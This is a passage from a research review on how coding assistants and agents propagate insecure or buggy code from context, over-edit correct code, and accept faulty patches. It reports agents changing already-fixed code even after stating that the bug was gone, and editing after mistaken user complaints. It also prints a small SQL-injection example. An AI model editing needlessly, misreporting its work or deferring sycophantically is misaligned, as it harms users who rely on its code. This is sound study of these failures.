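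The prompt in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* matches the first row but also forbids additional comments, so the model can't warn about a bug. This restriction had little effect on the paper's results because the line where the bug could appear had not yet been written. It would matter a great deal if researchers used the same prompt with planted bugs.

Suppose a model detects the bug in 80 of 100 unfinished functions. It repairs all 80 when it can return the whole function. When it can only continue the code, it works around the bug in only 30, because the other 50 functions can't be fixed without changing an earlier line. Its score falls from 80% to 30%, although it detected the same bugs. Someone who saw only the second score might conclude that the model imitates flawed code most of the time.

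*Next Edit Prediction* (2025) points out that ordinary code completion only makes suggestions at the cursor, while editing through chat makes programmers stop and describe what they want. Next-edit models are meant to avoid both problems by predicting where the next change should go and what it should be.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers both completions and next-edit suggestions. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a completion inserts code at the cursor, while an ordinary next-edit suggestion can cover the two lines before the cursor and the five after it. If the cursor is on the line below `total += i`, that range just includes the faulty loop. With another line in between, only a third type of suggestion, for more distant edits, could repair it. Completion accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities to suggest an edit,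 so in most cases Copilot can't offer a repair of earlier code, however capable the model is.

A low score in a continue-only test can therefore accurately reflect what a programmer would get from autocomplete without showing much about the model's disposition. To tell them apart, researchers could give a model the same flawed starts in both formats, along with sound versions for comparison. If the model repaired the loop when it could return the whole function but wrote `return total` when it could only continue, the format would be its main limitation. If it wrote `return total` both times, it more likely missed the bug or imitated it. Repeating the test on the model before and after training on unit-test rewards would show whether the training changed its response.

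## Do coding assistants and agents copy insecure patterns from surrounding code?

Insecure code is a good test of copying because functional tests rarely catch security flaws, so unit-test rewards do little to discourage them. Several studies have placed insecure code near where a tool must write new code. They measure propagation, which is when a flaw in related existing code reappears in the new code, but most don't measure repair.

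### One example function above the cursor

The earliest clear result comes from Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, who tested GitHub Copilot when it still ran on a descendant of Codex. In one experiment, Copilot had to write a Python function that removes an email address from a subscription database. The risk was SQL injection, the flaw in the login function described earlier. Two lines illustrate the difference:

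```python
db.execute("DELETE FROM subs WHERE email = '" + email + "'")   # insecure
db.execute("DELETE FROM subs WHERE email = %s", (email,))      # secure
```

Both lines remove an ordinary address. If an attacker enters `' OR '1'='1` as the address, the insecure line deletes every subscription, while the secure one searches for that exact text and finds no match.

The researchers requested 25 suggestions for each version of the prompt, dropped any that weren't valid programs, and checked the rest for SQL injection.

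| Database function added above the new one | Valid suggestions | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 6 |
| A secure one | 18 | 0 |
| A vulnerable one | 18 | 17 |

No other change to the prompt had nearly as strong an effect. Asking for secure code in the comment above the function didn't visibly help (10 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable). Pearce and colleagues suggest that the best predictor of vulnerable SQL in a project is other vulnerable SQL in the same project, a pattern that a text predictor would learn from its training data. But each row of the table comes from a single prompt, so we can't use 17 of 18 to estimate how often Copilot copied insecure code in general.

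### Flawed code inside comments

Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment. The computer ignores such lines, but a coding assistant still reads them. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether flaws in commented-out code return in new code. The study ran Copilot and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in assistant) with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models.

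The researchers took 1,000 Python files in which a code scanner had found a flaw. They cut out the flawed lines and put them back as a comment, at one of eleven positions from eight lines above the gap to three lines below it. The assistant filled the gap, and the scanner checked whether the original flaw had returned. Only 207 of the flaws were security vulnerabilities, and most of the rest were general defects or maintainability problems.

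In one control condition, the assistant saw the file with the gap and no added comment. In the other, the comment contained randomly chosen sound code of the same length. The table shows how many of 1,000 completions had the original flaw. The instruction in the last column told the assistant not to refer to the commented-out code.

| Assistant and model | No comment | Flawed comment, worst position | Flawed comment one line below | Same position, with instruction |
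|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 615 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 658 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 585 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 763 | 751 | 714 |

Comments containing flawed code increased the number of flaws at every position, by 21–25% on average. The largest relative increase was 58.17%, for Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose share of flawed completions rose from 41.6% to 65.8%. The assistants produced fewer flaws when the comment contained randomly chosen sound code than when it contained flawed code.

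The random-comment control doesn't show whether the assistants copy whatever fits the gap, as Copilot seemed to do with the SQL functions. The flawed comment contained the lines missing from the gap, while the random comment was unrelated to them. A commented-out *corrected* version of the same lines would have answered the question. The numbers were also high without any comment, which suggests that many of these flaws were the obvious thing to write there, or that the models had seen the public files in training.

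Huang and colleagues found that flaws still became more common when they deleted the second half of each comment. They conclude that the assistants work out the rest of the defect by reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the first half is often enough to reproduce the flaw. In the paper's main example, the flaw is a call that sets up an encrypted connection without specifying a protocol version. An assistant that copies the start of the call and finishes it in the usual way will also leave out the version.

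The instruction to ignore the commented-out code reduced flawed completions by 5–22%. This understates its effect, because many of the flaws would have appeared even without the comment. Of the flaws that the comment had added, the instruction removed about 55% for Copilot with GPT-4o, 29% for Copilot with Claude and 23% for Cursor with Claude. For Cursor with GPT-4o, flawed completions fell below the level without a comment. The researchers didn't test the instruction on files without a comment, so the instruction may also have made the assistants more careful in general.

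### Recent edits and deleted code

Besides the open file, next-edit tools draw on recently viewed files and recent edits. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, put insecure Java code into one of these sources at a time and left safe but unfinished code at the cursor. They tested Zeta, an open next-edit model, with 100 runs per type of risk, and four commercial editors with ten cases each.

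When the recent edits contained insecure database queries, Zeta copied the pattern in 33% of runs. The commercial editors did so in 55% of cases on average, ranging from 0% in Zed to 80% in Cursor. Zed uses Zeta, so the difference between 0% and 33% shows how much these figures can depend on a handful of cases or on how an editor assembles its prompt.

Deleting the insecure code did not reliably remove its influence. In another test, a simulated programmer typed a password directly into the code and then undid the edit. Zeta suggested the password again in every run, and the commercial editors did so in 90% of cases. The edit history still contained the deleted password, which the models apparently treated as a sign of what the programmer wanted.

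One of the tests came closer to measuring repair. A file contained several database queries with the same vulnerability, and the programmer fixed one of them. Even with that fix in the recent edits, Zeta's suggestions skipped remaining vulnerable queries in 90% of runs, compared with 52.5% of cases in the commercial editors.

Lyu and colleagues designed these situations to trigger failures, and they note that the rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. They also didn't run the same cases with secure code in the edit history, so it is unclear how many of the insecure suggestions the edit history caused.

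### The same task beside secure and insecure code

A coding agent searches a project itself, so it can choose which existing code to follow. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) is the most careful test of how agents make this choice. The researchers gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of related code elsewhere in the project. All the agents ran on recent reasoning models.

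In the most tightly controlled part of the study, an agent had to write a small web application from a detailed specification. There were 24 specifications, each in four combinations of programming language and framework, for a total of 96 tasks. In one condition, the project was otherwise empty. In the others, it contained up to five finished applications, either all secure or all insecure. These applications were unrelated to the new one, so the agent could ignore them. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all the functional tests and withstood a set of attacks.

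Insecure neighbors lowered the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbors. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbors raised the share by 4.4 points on average, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent made 288 attempts per condition, so the difference between two conditions has a standard error of up to about four points, and the drop for any single agent is weak evidence. The average gap of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbors is much harder to attribute to chance.

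The other part used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. The researchers started from known memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. They removed the code around each flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description that didn't mention the danger. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. The researchers made 20 such pairs and ran each agent five times on each version. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the flaw no longer crashed it.

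The effect was much larger here. All five agents succeeded more often near secure code than near insecure code, by an average of 35.4 percentage points and a range of 25.0 to 49.0. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, succeeding in 91% of attempts near secure code and 42% near insecure code, which is equivalent to about ten of the twenty tasks switching from secure to vulnerable.

These tasks had no version without related code, because the missing lines depended on the rest of the project. The 35.4 points therefore combine the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones. In the web tasks, the help was at least as large as the harm.

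### Two attempts at the same function

One pair of tasks comes from OpenSC, a library for working with smart cards. The missing code has to build the path of a new file on the card. It adds a two-byte identifier to the parent folder's path and tries the next identifier if the resulting path already exists. The path is stored in a fixed-length array, so adding the identifier writes past the end if the parent's path nearly fills the array.

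Another file in the project does the same job for a different type of card. In simplified form, its code looks like this:

```c
path = parent_path;
if (path.length >= MAX_LENGTH - 2)       /* only in the secure version */
    return ERROR;
path.bytes[path.length++] = id / 256;
path.bytes[path.length++] = id % 256;
```

In the insecure version of the project, the researchers left out the length check. They gave the agent the same task description in both versions, with an instruction to leave all code outside the gap unchanged.

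GPT-5.6 Sol found the related function in both projects and wrote that the function's logic matched the request. In the secure project, it wrote that it would apply the block "verbatim", and its code included the length check. In the insecure project, it copied the same steps without the check, and the test input crashed the program.

The agent followed the existing function in both attempts, and in the secure project that function happened to contain the check. The successful attempt is therefore not much better evidence of careful checking than the failed one. Part of the 91% success rate beside secure code may likewise come from copying rather than judgment about security.

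The agents may have seen some of these public projects in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its attempts, but had no network access. But memory can't easily explain the gap between the two versions of the project, because the task and the model's training were the same for both.

### A wider set of real vulnerabilities

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with a different method. The researchers built 145 tasks from publicly reported vulnerabilities in 51 projects and tested six language models, with selected parts of the project in the prompt. The models were not told that security mattered. Each answer had to pass functional tests and was then tested against a working attack.

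One task came from an image library whose GIF reader could divide by zero if an image had a width of zero. The library's other image readers checked for this. When the prompt included one of those checks, GPT-5.4 reproduced it and wrote secure code in every run. When the prompt instead included any of four other selections of code without such a check, the model's answer passed all functional tests but was vulnerable to the attack in every run. A unit-test reward based on those tests would have scored all these answers equally.

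Across the tasks, the share of answers that passed their functional tests but were open to attack rose by 6.3 percentage points when one insecure example was added to the prompt, even though the prompt also contained the relevant safeguard. Removing a safeguard lowered the share of secure answers by up to 8.1 points.

These effects are much smaller than the 35.4 points in the C and C++ projects, probably in part because of the choice of tasks. Sun and colleagues looked for flaws with very similar code elsewhere in the project. Of 804 suitable flaws, only 253 had a close enough match, and the researchers reviewed about 50 of those and kept 20. They also compared a project where most of the related code was secure with one where most of it was insecure, whereas Yu and colleagues added a single bad example and kept the good one visible. The larger figure therefore applies to tasks where the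 project contains very similar code to copy.

Agents can also write insecure code without copying any. Yu and colleagues examined what coding agents had read while working and found the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of cases. An agent that never opens the file containing a length check, for example, may leave the check out simply because it hasn't seen it.

### What instructions change

Sun and colleagues repeated their tests with a sentence or two added to the prompt. One addition was an instruction to follow the project's structure and style, another was a warning to be careful with existing code and not bring in bugs from it, and a third was a general reminder to follow good security practice.

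| Addition to the prompt | Gap between secure and insecure C/C++ projects |
|---|---|
| None | 25–49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39–55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow good security practice | 11–32 points |

Asking the agents to follow the existing style widened the gap for all five. Many programmers would make this request without thinking about security. In the web tasks, it doubled the harm that insecure neighboring code did to GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9.0 points, but it also increased the benefit of secure neighboring code.

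The warning about existing code narrowed the gap for every agent in the C and C++ projects, but its effect was less consistent in the web tasks. There, compared with no added instruction, it removed the harm from insecure neighbors for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also gained less from secure neighbors with this warning than with the style request. This suggests that they relied less on existing code overall, instead of distinguishing secure examples from insecure ones.

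The security reminder improved results beside both secure and insecure code. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt in the secure C and C++ projects and in 68% of attempts in the insecure ones, up from 42%. The reminder was one generic sentence that didn't mention memory or array lengths, so the model must already have been able to write many of the missing checks. This fits with the finding that agents often recognized the copied flaw when the researchers asked them to review their code. But a gap of 32 points remained between the secure and insecure projects, so the reminder fell far short of canceling the influence of the insecure code.

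### Copying a template or matching the general quality

A model might reproduce flaws because it takes them as a sign of a careless author, like the one in the invented example at the start of the report, and matches the general quality of the code. It could also use a particular piece of code as a template and copy whatever flaw it contains. Flaws that have no place in the new code should still lead the model to write worse code under the first explanation, but not under the second.

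Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents neighboring applications whose vulnerabilities didn't apply to the task. For example, a neighbor might build unsafe database queries when the new application had no place for that type of weakness. If the agents were matching the project's general quality, these neighbors should also have made the agents' code less secure. Security changed only slightly, and in different directions for different agents, even though the prompt told them to follow the existing style. That instruction had amplified the effect of relevant flaws.

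In a related test, the researchers gave the neighboring code one type of weakness at a time. The agents' code became more vulnerable mainly to attacks on that weakness. The increases were clearest for poorly protected passwords, access to files outside the permitted folder, and web pages that run an attacker's script. Vulnerability to a given attack changed little when the neighboring code was secure against it but had some other weakness.

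Both results suggest that agents use existing code as a template. If so, training would have to teach them to check that code before copying it, which is similar to the checking that a bug-repair task rewards.

The evidence against quality matching has a weakness, however, because the insecure applications gave little sign of a careless author. They were tidy programs that passed all their functional tests and differed from the secure versions by a few small patches. A project full of confusing names, duplicated code and half-finished functions might affect an agent differently. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same code, but it didn't scan the code they wrote, so it can't settle this question. A general effect of one or two points would also have been hard to detect in the web tasks.

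The 2021 version of Copilot showed faint signs of matching the quality of its prompt. When Pearce and colleagues misspelled words throughout the prompt, the number of vulnerable suggestions rose from 6 of 25 to 13 of 23, although spelling has nothing to do with database security. But removing the comment that described the function had about the same effect (13 of 25), and they tested 16 variations of the prompt, so a few large differences could easily arise by chance.

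Copying from existing code is often sensible, because that code shows how a project handles errors, names variables and accesses its database, and following it usually produces something that works. Unit-test rewards could plausibly strengthen this habit, since code adapted from a working function is likely to pass functional tests and a copied security flaw doesn't lower the reward. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

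If agents use flawed code as a template, each copy could become a template for the next. Sun and colleagues found that five neighbors had a stronger effect than one, whether the effect was good or bad, but they studied only a single step. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) provides some evidence about longer sequences, because it had agents build on their own earlier changes. Two-thirds of those projects already failed some earlier tests when the next task began. The agents almost never fixed these failures, even though the failures made the new task harder. These were functional bugs, so the result is more about leaving flaws in place than about copying them.

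### Why the results don't isolate the effect of training

In 2021, the share of Copilot's suggestions that were vulnerable rose from 0% beside a secure function to 94% beside an insecure one, while the gap for the agents of 2026 was at most 49 points. Any of several differences between the studies could account for the smaller gap, so it is not clear evidence of progress or of an effect of reinforcement learning. The Copilot figures come from one database function in Python, and the newer ones from 20 memory-safety tasks in C and C++. Copilot received the example in its prompt, whereas the agents had to find it. The older study also did not measure whether the code worked.

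The newer studies can't answer the question on their own either, because Sun and colleagues tested only finished products, and none of the comparisons includes the same model before reinforcement learning. Comparing the five agents with each other doesn't help, since they differ in far more than their reinforcement learning. The C and C++ results also rest on only 20 tasks from five projects, with one known attack for each.

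*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) made a matched comparison at an earlier stage of training, between three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and found that tuning reduced vulnerable output by at most 8.1%. However, the prompts contained insecure instructions in comments, not flawed code, and the study didn't test the effect of reinforcement learning.

Researchers could run the 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks on one model before and after training with unit-test rewards. The earlier version might be poor at searching a project, so putting the related function directly in the prompt, as in the Copilot experiment, would be fairer. They would also need to report separate scores for tasks with secure and insecure surrounding code, because the gap between the two would shrink whether the model had learned to add missing checks or had merely stopped using good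 examples.

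## Do current models change code only where it needs changing?

A model with sound judgment would fix broken code and leave correct code alone. Several studies have tested released models on one or both of these. Their results show how well fully trained models can tell which code needs changing. They can't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because the studies don't include the same models from before that training, and their prompts nearly always report a bug.

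### Planted bugs in short programs

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how much correct code a model changes while fixing a bug. The researchers took correct solutions to programming problems and had language models introduce bugs by inserting, deleting or replacing a single line. They kept a bug only if it made the program fail its tests. They combined up to four bugs in one program, spacing them at least three lines apart to keep them independent.

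As with the PreciseCoder reward described earlier, the researchers test the model's fix for each bug separately and look for the smallest part of it that still works. Edit precision is then:

$$\text{edit precision}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_i s_i\,\min(m_i,\;g_i+2)$$

*E* is the number of lines the model edited. For bug *i*, *s* is 1 if the change fixes it and 0 if not, *m* is the number of lines in the smallest part of the change that still fixes the bug, and *g* is the number of lines in the reference fix, which is 1 here. The extra 2 allows for fixes slightly longer than the reference. If a model edits ten lines to fix one bug and only two are needed, its precision is 2/10, or 20%. If the fix fails, its precision is zero.

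Nine models attempted 5,751 programs, with an instruction to make only minimal edits. The table shows seven of them, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Edit precision | Bugs fixed | Programs passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 56.6 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 51.7 | 75.6 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
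| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

No model passed 72% precision, partly because the benchmark gives no credit for failed fixes. A model that misses a fifth of the bugs therefore loses precision even if it never changes a correct line. The benchmark also excludes 1,838 easy programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. With those included, the best score was 78.1%. On a separate set of 484 programs with longer bugs, some of them from real projects, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8%.

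Needless edits account for much of the rest. The researchers inspected a sample of imperfect answers. Some passed the tests and fixed every planted bug but still lost precision, and about two thirds of these had changed correct lines elsewhere in the program. Another 14% used a longer fix than necessary, 10% added redundant checks, and 8% rewrote the whole solution.

The reasoning versions of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed more tests than their counterparts but had lower precision. Ke and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues found a similar effect from training on test results alone. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the reasoning versions could write four times as much output and may have been trained differently in other ways.

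The prompt asked for minimal edits, so these scores are weak evidence of what the models would do by default. Without that request, on a sample of programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision dropped by about 40 points and GPT-5.1 Codex's fell below 20%. Giving models test results and more attempts raised their pass rates but didn't make their edits more precise.

### Asking a model to keep the original code

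Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of such a request on many more models. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 Python functions. The functions averaged 110 tokens, and half of the reference fixes changed only one token. One prompt ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. The other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

For each successful fix, the researchers divided the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced by the length of the longer of the two programs, then subtracted the same figure for the reference fix. Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this excess averaged 19.5% with the plain request and 13.1% with the added clause. For a function of average length, that is a drop from about 21 unnecessary tokens to 14.

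The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the average pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Models therefore don't generally need large edits to fix these bugs. They make large edits by default, and a short request partly changes this.

One function needed only a one-line fix for an off-by-one error, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values, none of which the tests required. To see how common such additions were, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 successful fixes that had an excess of at least 50%. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% rewrote the solution instead of correcting it. About 35% changed what the function returned or how it affected other data, in ways the tests didn't catch.

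Reasoning had no consistent effect. The table shows the average excess of each model's successful fixes, in percent.

| Model | Plain request, no reasoning | Plain request, reasoning | Request to preserve code, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 21.8 |
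| GPT-5.5 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |

The choice of model mattered far more than whether it reasoned. Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits and passed about 92% of the tasks without reasoning, while GPT-5.5 made four times as much unnecessary change and passed 81%. Both companies train their models extensively after text prediction, so such training does not inevitably make a model rewrite as much as GPT-5.5 does.

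### Imitating small fixes or rewarding them

Zhu and colleagues also compared four ways of training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make small edits. The first was imitating the reference fixes, which, as described earlier, taught the model to undo particular types of damage. The next two used eight of the model's own attempts at each program. In one, the model imitated its three smallest successful fixes. In the other, direct preference optimization, it learned to prefer its smallest successful fix to its largest. The fourth was reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests and a penalty for excess edits.

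The researchers then tested all four versions on new kinds of bugs and on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems on which the model had scored 32.6% before this training.

| Training method | New kinds of bugs fixed | Excess edits | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference fixes | 45.8% | −0.8% | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own smallest fixes | 78.0% | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Preferring its smallest fix to its largest | 78.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
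| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 5.0% | 33.2% |

The three methods that used the model's own answers fixed about the same share of new bugs, so reinforcement learning was not the only way to teach a skill that generalized. Its advantages were that it made smaller edits and didn't reduce general coding ability. The negative figure in the first row covers only successful fixes, so it doesn't offset the many failures.

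The reward heavily penalized excess edits, so this result doesn't show that unit-test rewards teach models to limit their edits. A failed fix scored −0.2, while a successful one scored 0.1 minus its excess. A working fix with an excess of 0.35 therefore scored −0.25, lower than a failed one. Without the penalty, as noted earlier, the model's edits were much larger.

### Larger projects with a real bug

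Evidence from whole projects is more favorable to the models. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified issues, written by 18 models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They divided each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

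The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but most of the additions were new tests and documentation. When the researchers counted only blocks of working code, an average of 11% of an agent's patch was unneeded, compared with 14% of a developer's. The unneeded share was 10% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for GPT-6 Astra and 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This share had almost no correlation with how many issues a model resolved.

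The tests may overlook code that is needed, so the researchers also applied a stricter check. They had a model write small programs to compare how the code behaved with and without each block. A block that wasn't needed to pass the tests still counted as needed if it made the code behave more like the developers' version. By this standard, 7.5% of the agents' code was unneeded, compared with 3% of the developers'. However, the check favors developers because it uses their own patch as the reference, so any block of theirs that changes behavior counts as needed. It is therefore unclear whether agents or developers make more needless changes.

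Agents were not good at spotting their own unneeded code. When Goel and colleagues asked them to justify each part of their patches and drop what they couldn't justify, the agents removed only 36% of the blocks counted as unneeded under the stricter check. Most of the unneeded code also changed what the program did, so a reviewer couldn't safely ignore it.

Every patch in this analysis had resolved a real issue. The agents were right to change something, and the only question was how much.

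### A bug report about code that already works

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reports of bugs that had already been fixed, which are common in real projects. Their benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the developers' fix, then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the working code unchanged, though the agent could still add tests, comments or documentation.

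Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, made needless changes in 35–65% of cases. They did so even though they could run the code and read the project's history, where the latest saved change was the fix.

More reasoning had no significant effect. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest of four reasoning effort levels and 65.8% at the highest. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test can't rule out a small benefit.

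The wording of the request mattered more. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code cut the share of cases where it left the code alone from 60.5% to 36.5%. Telling the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it didn't help either model tested with this prompt. When told to reproduce the bug and make no changes if it was gone, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 80.5%, up from 65.0%.

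Some agents made changes even after finding that the bug was gone. In about a quarter of the runs where Sonnet 4.6 made a needless edit, it had stated that the problem was already fixed. It concluded this about equally often under the two instructions to reproduce the bug (79.5% and 81.0%), but it left the code alone more often when the instruction allowed it to.

### A fix that doesn't work

Leaving code alone is good judgment only if the code is correct, so Gloaguen and colleagues ran a second test with a faulty fix already in place. They had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the issues and kept 150 patches that failed the tests. They then gave Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini the patched project and the original bug report.

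On tasks that included a faulty patch, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. They resolved the issue in only 8.7% and 5.3% of cases, compared with 27.3% and 24.4% on the same tasks without the patch.

This is one of the most direct measurements of whether current models accept flawed code. The flaw was in code written by another model, in the part of the project the agent had to work on, and the bug report described what should have worked. The agents did worse with a flawed attempt than with none, so task difficulty was not the only problem. Dinh and colleagues found the same effect in early models.

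Nearly all of the drop came from cases where the agents changed nothing. When Sonnet 4.6 did edit the patched code, it resolved the issue about 30% of the time (8.7 out of 29.3), close to its success rate without the patch. GPT-5.4 mini did so about 23% of the time, also close to its rate without the patch. The agents may have chosen to edit the easier cases, but there is no sign that the faulty patch made their own repairs worse. They mostly failed by accepting the patch as a fix, which is different from copying its mistakes into new code.

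The table compares the two tests. "With permission" means the prompt told the agent to try to reproduce the bug and to change nothing if it was gone. All figures are percentages.

| Result | Sonnet 4.6 | With permission | GPT-5.4 mini | With permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code that was already fixed | 35.0 | 19.5 | 39.5 | 11.5 |
| Changed code with a faulty fix | 29.3 | 18.7 | 22.7 | 6.4 |
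| Resolved the issue despite the faulty fix | 8.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

Both agents changed correct code (first row) at least as often as faulty code (second row). An agent that could tell good fixes from bad ones would rarely change correct code and usually change faulty code. The rows come from different sets of tasks, and the faulty patches probably came from harder ones, so the exact differences mean little. But allowing the agents to do nothing lowered the figures in both rows, which suggests that it made them less likely to edit any code, but no better at judging it.

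That prompt also told the agents to reproduce the bug, which should have helped them discover that a patch didn't work. The faulty patches may have handled the example in the bug report but failed in other cases. An agent that tried only that example would conclude that the issue was fixed, just as a wrong patch passes a weak test suite.

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) also suggests that models have a general readiness to edit that is partly separate from their ability to find bugs. When repeatedly asked to fix programs, the models reported bugs in correct programs, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. Some repeatedly added and removed the same changes. The paper also identifies a direction in the models' internal activity that can be adjusted to make them edit more or less readily.

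Models face a similar trade-off when users complain about their code. In Bui (2026), *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, four Gemini models edited their code after 56–80% of mistaken complaints from a simulated user. Instructions to stand firm led Gemini 3.5 Flash to leave its code unchanged after 54–70% of valid bug reports. When the agents instead recorded what they had checked before reading the complaint, they made needless edits after only 23–50% of mistaken complaints, and Gemini 3.5 Flash still attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports. The samples are small, but they suggest that a record of earlier checks can help an agent judge when to edit, whereas a general instruction only makes it more or less willing to edit.

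### Does training teach agents to act?

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the needless edits to an "action bias", which they argue probably comes from reinforcement learning because the training tasks nearly always require a change. An agent that returns the code untouched fails those tasks, so it doesn't learn that leaving code alone can be right.

Their results fit this explanation. The agents often changed the code even after finding out that the bug was gone, and telling them that they could leave the code alone had a large effect. However, the researchers studied finished products rather than training a model to test the idea, and instruction tuning could also have taught those products to treat any request for a fix as an order to change something.

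Zhan and colleagues ran the closest test. After training on test results, their models returned fewer correct programs unchanged, but they returned many more unchanged when the training set included correct programs. This supports the explanation for short programs. However, the models already altered most correct programs before the experiment, so training without correct programs only strengthened an existing tendency.

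Some developers try to train models to limit their edits. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training tasks whose instructions list behavior that must not change, and an agent that breaks any of it gets no reward. This discourages harmful edits, but an unnecessary edit that breaks nothing doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

A habit of making changes also can't explain the results with faulty patches, because in most cases agents left those patches unchanged. They may have learned to stop once the reported problem seems to be gone, without checking whether the fix is complete. Adding already-fixed code to the training tasks would not correct that, and could make it worse by rewarding agents for leaving code alone. The tasks would also need to include plausible fixes that don't work, so that an agent could earn the full reward only by distinguishing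 them from fixes that do.

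## Do reasoning models notice bugs when nobody asks about them?

Current models can often find a bug when someone asks them to review code. The few studies that looked for unprompted warnings found that models seldom gave them.

Suppose a user shows a model the faulty `sum_to` function and asks whether it contains a bug. A correct answer shows that the model can find the error in the loop when it looks for one. If the user instead asks for type annotations, the model may not mention the bug, either because it never checked the loop or because it noticed the problem and kept to the task. A correct answer to the direct question therefore mainly helps to rule out a third explanation, that the model can't find the bug at all.

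### Finding bugs on request

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second network learned to predict these ratings, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques with high predicted ratings. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

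CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models in the study started from the same checkpoint, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effect of training. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model much better at finding bugs when the reward favors finding them. But this reward came from people's ratings of critiques, not from unit tests, and every prompt asked for a critique.

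The 2025 benchmark *Pull Requests with Bugs* has 60 code review questions, based on real GitHub code, that require a model to connect several pieces of information. Reasoning models, including Claude 3.7, scored up to 25% better than Llama models that don't reason. The models came from different companies, so reasoning training is only one possible cause of the difference.

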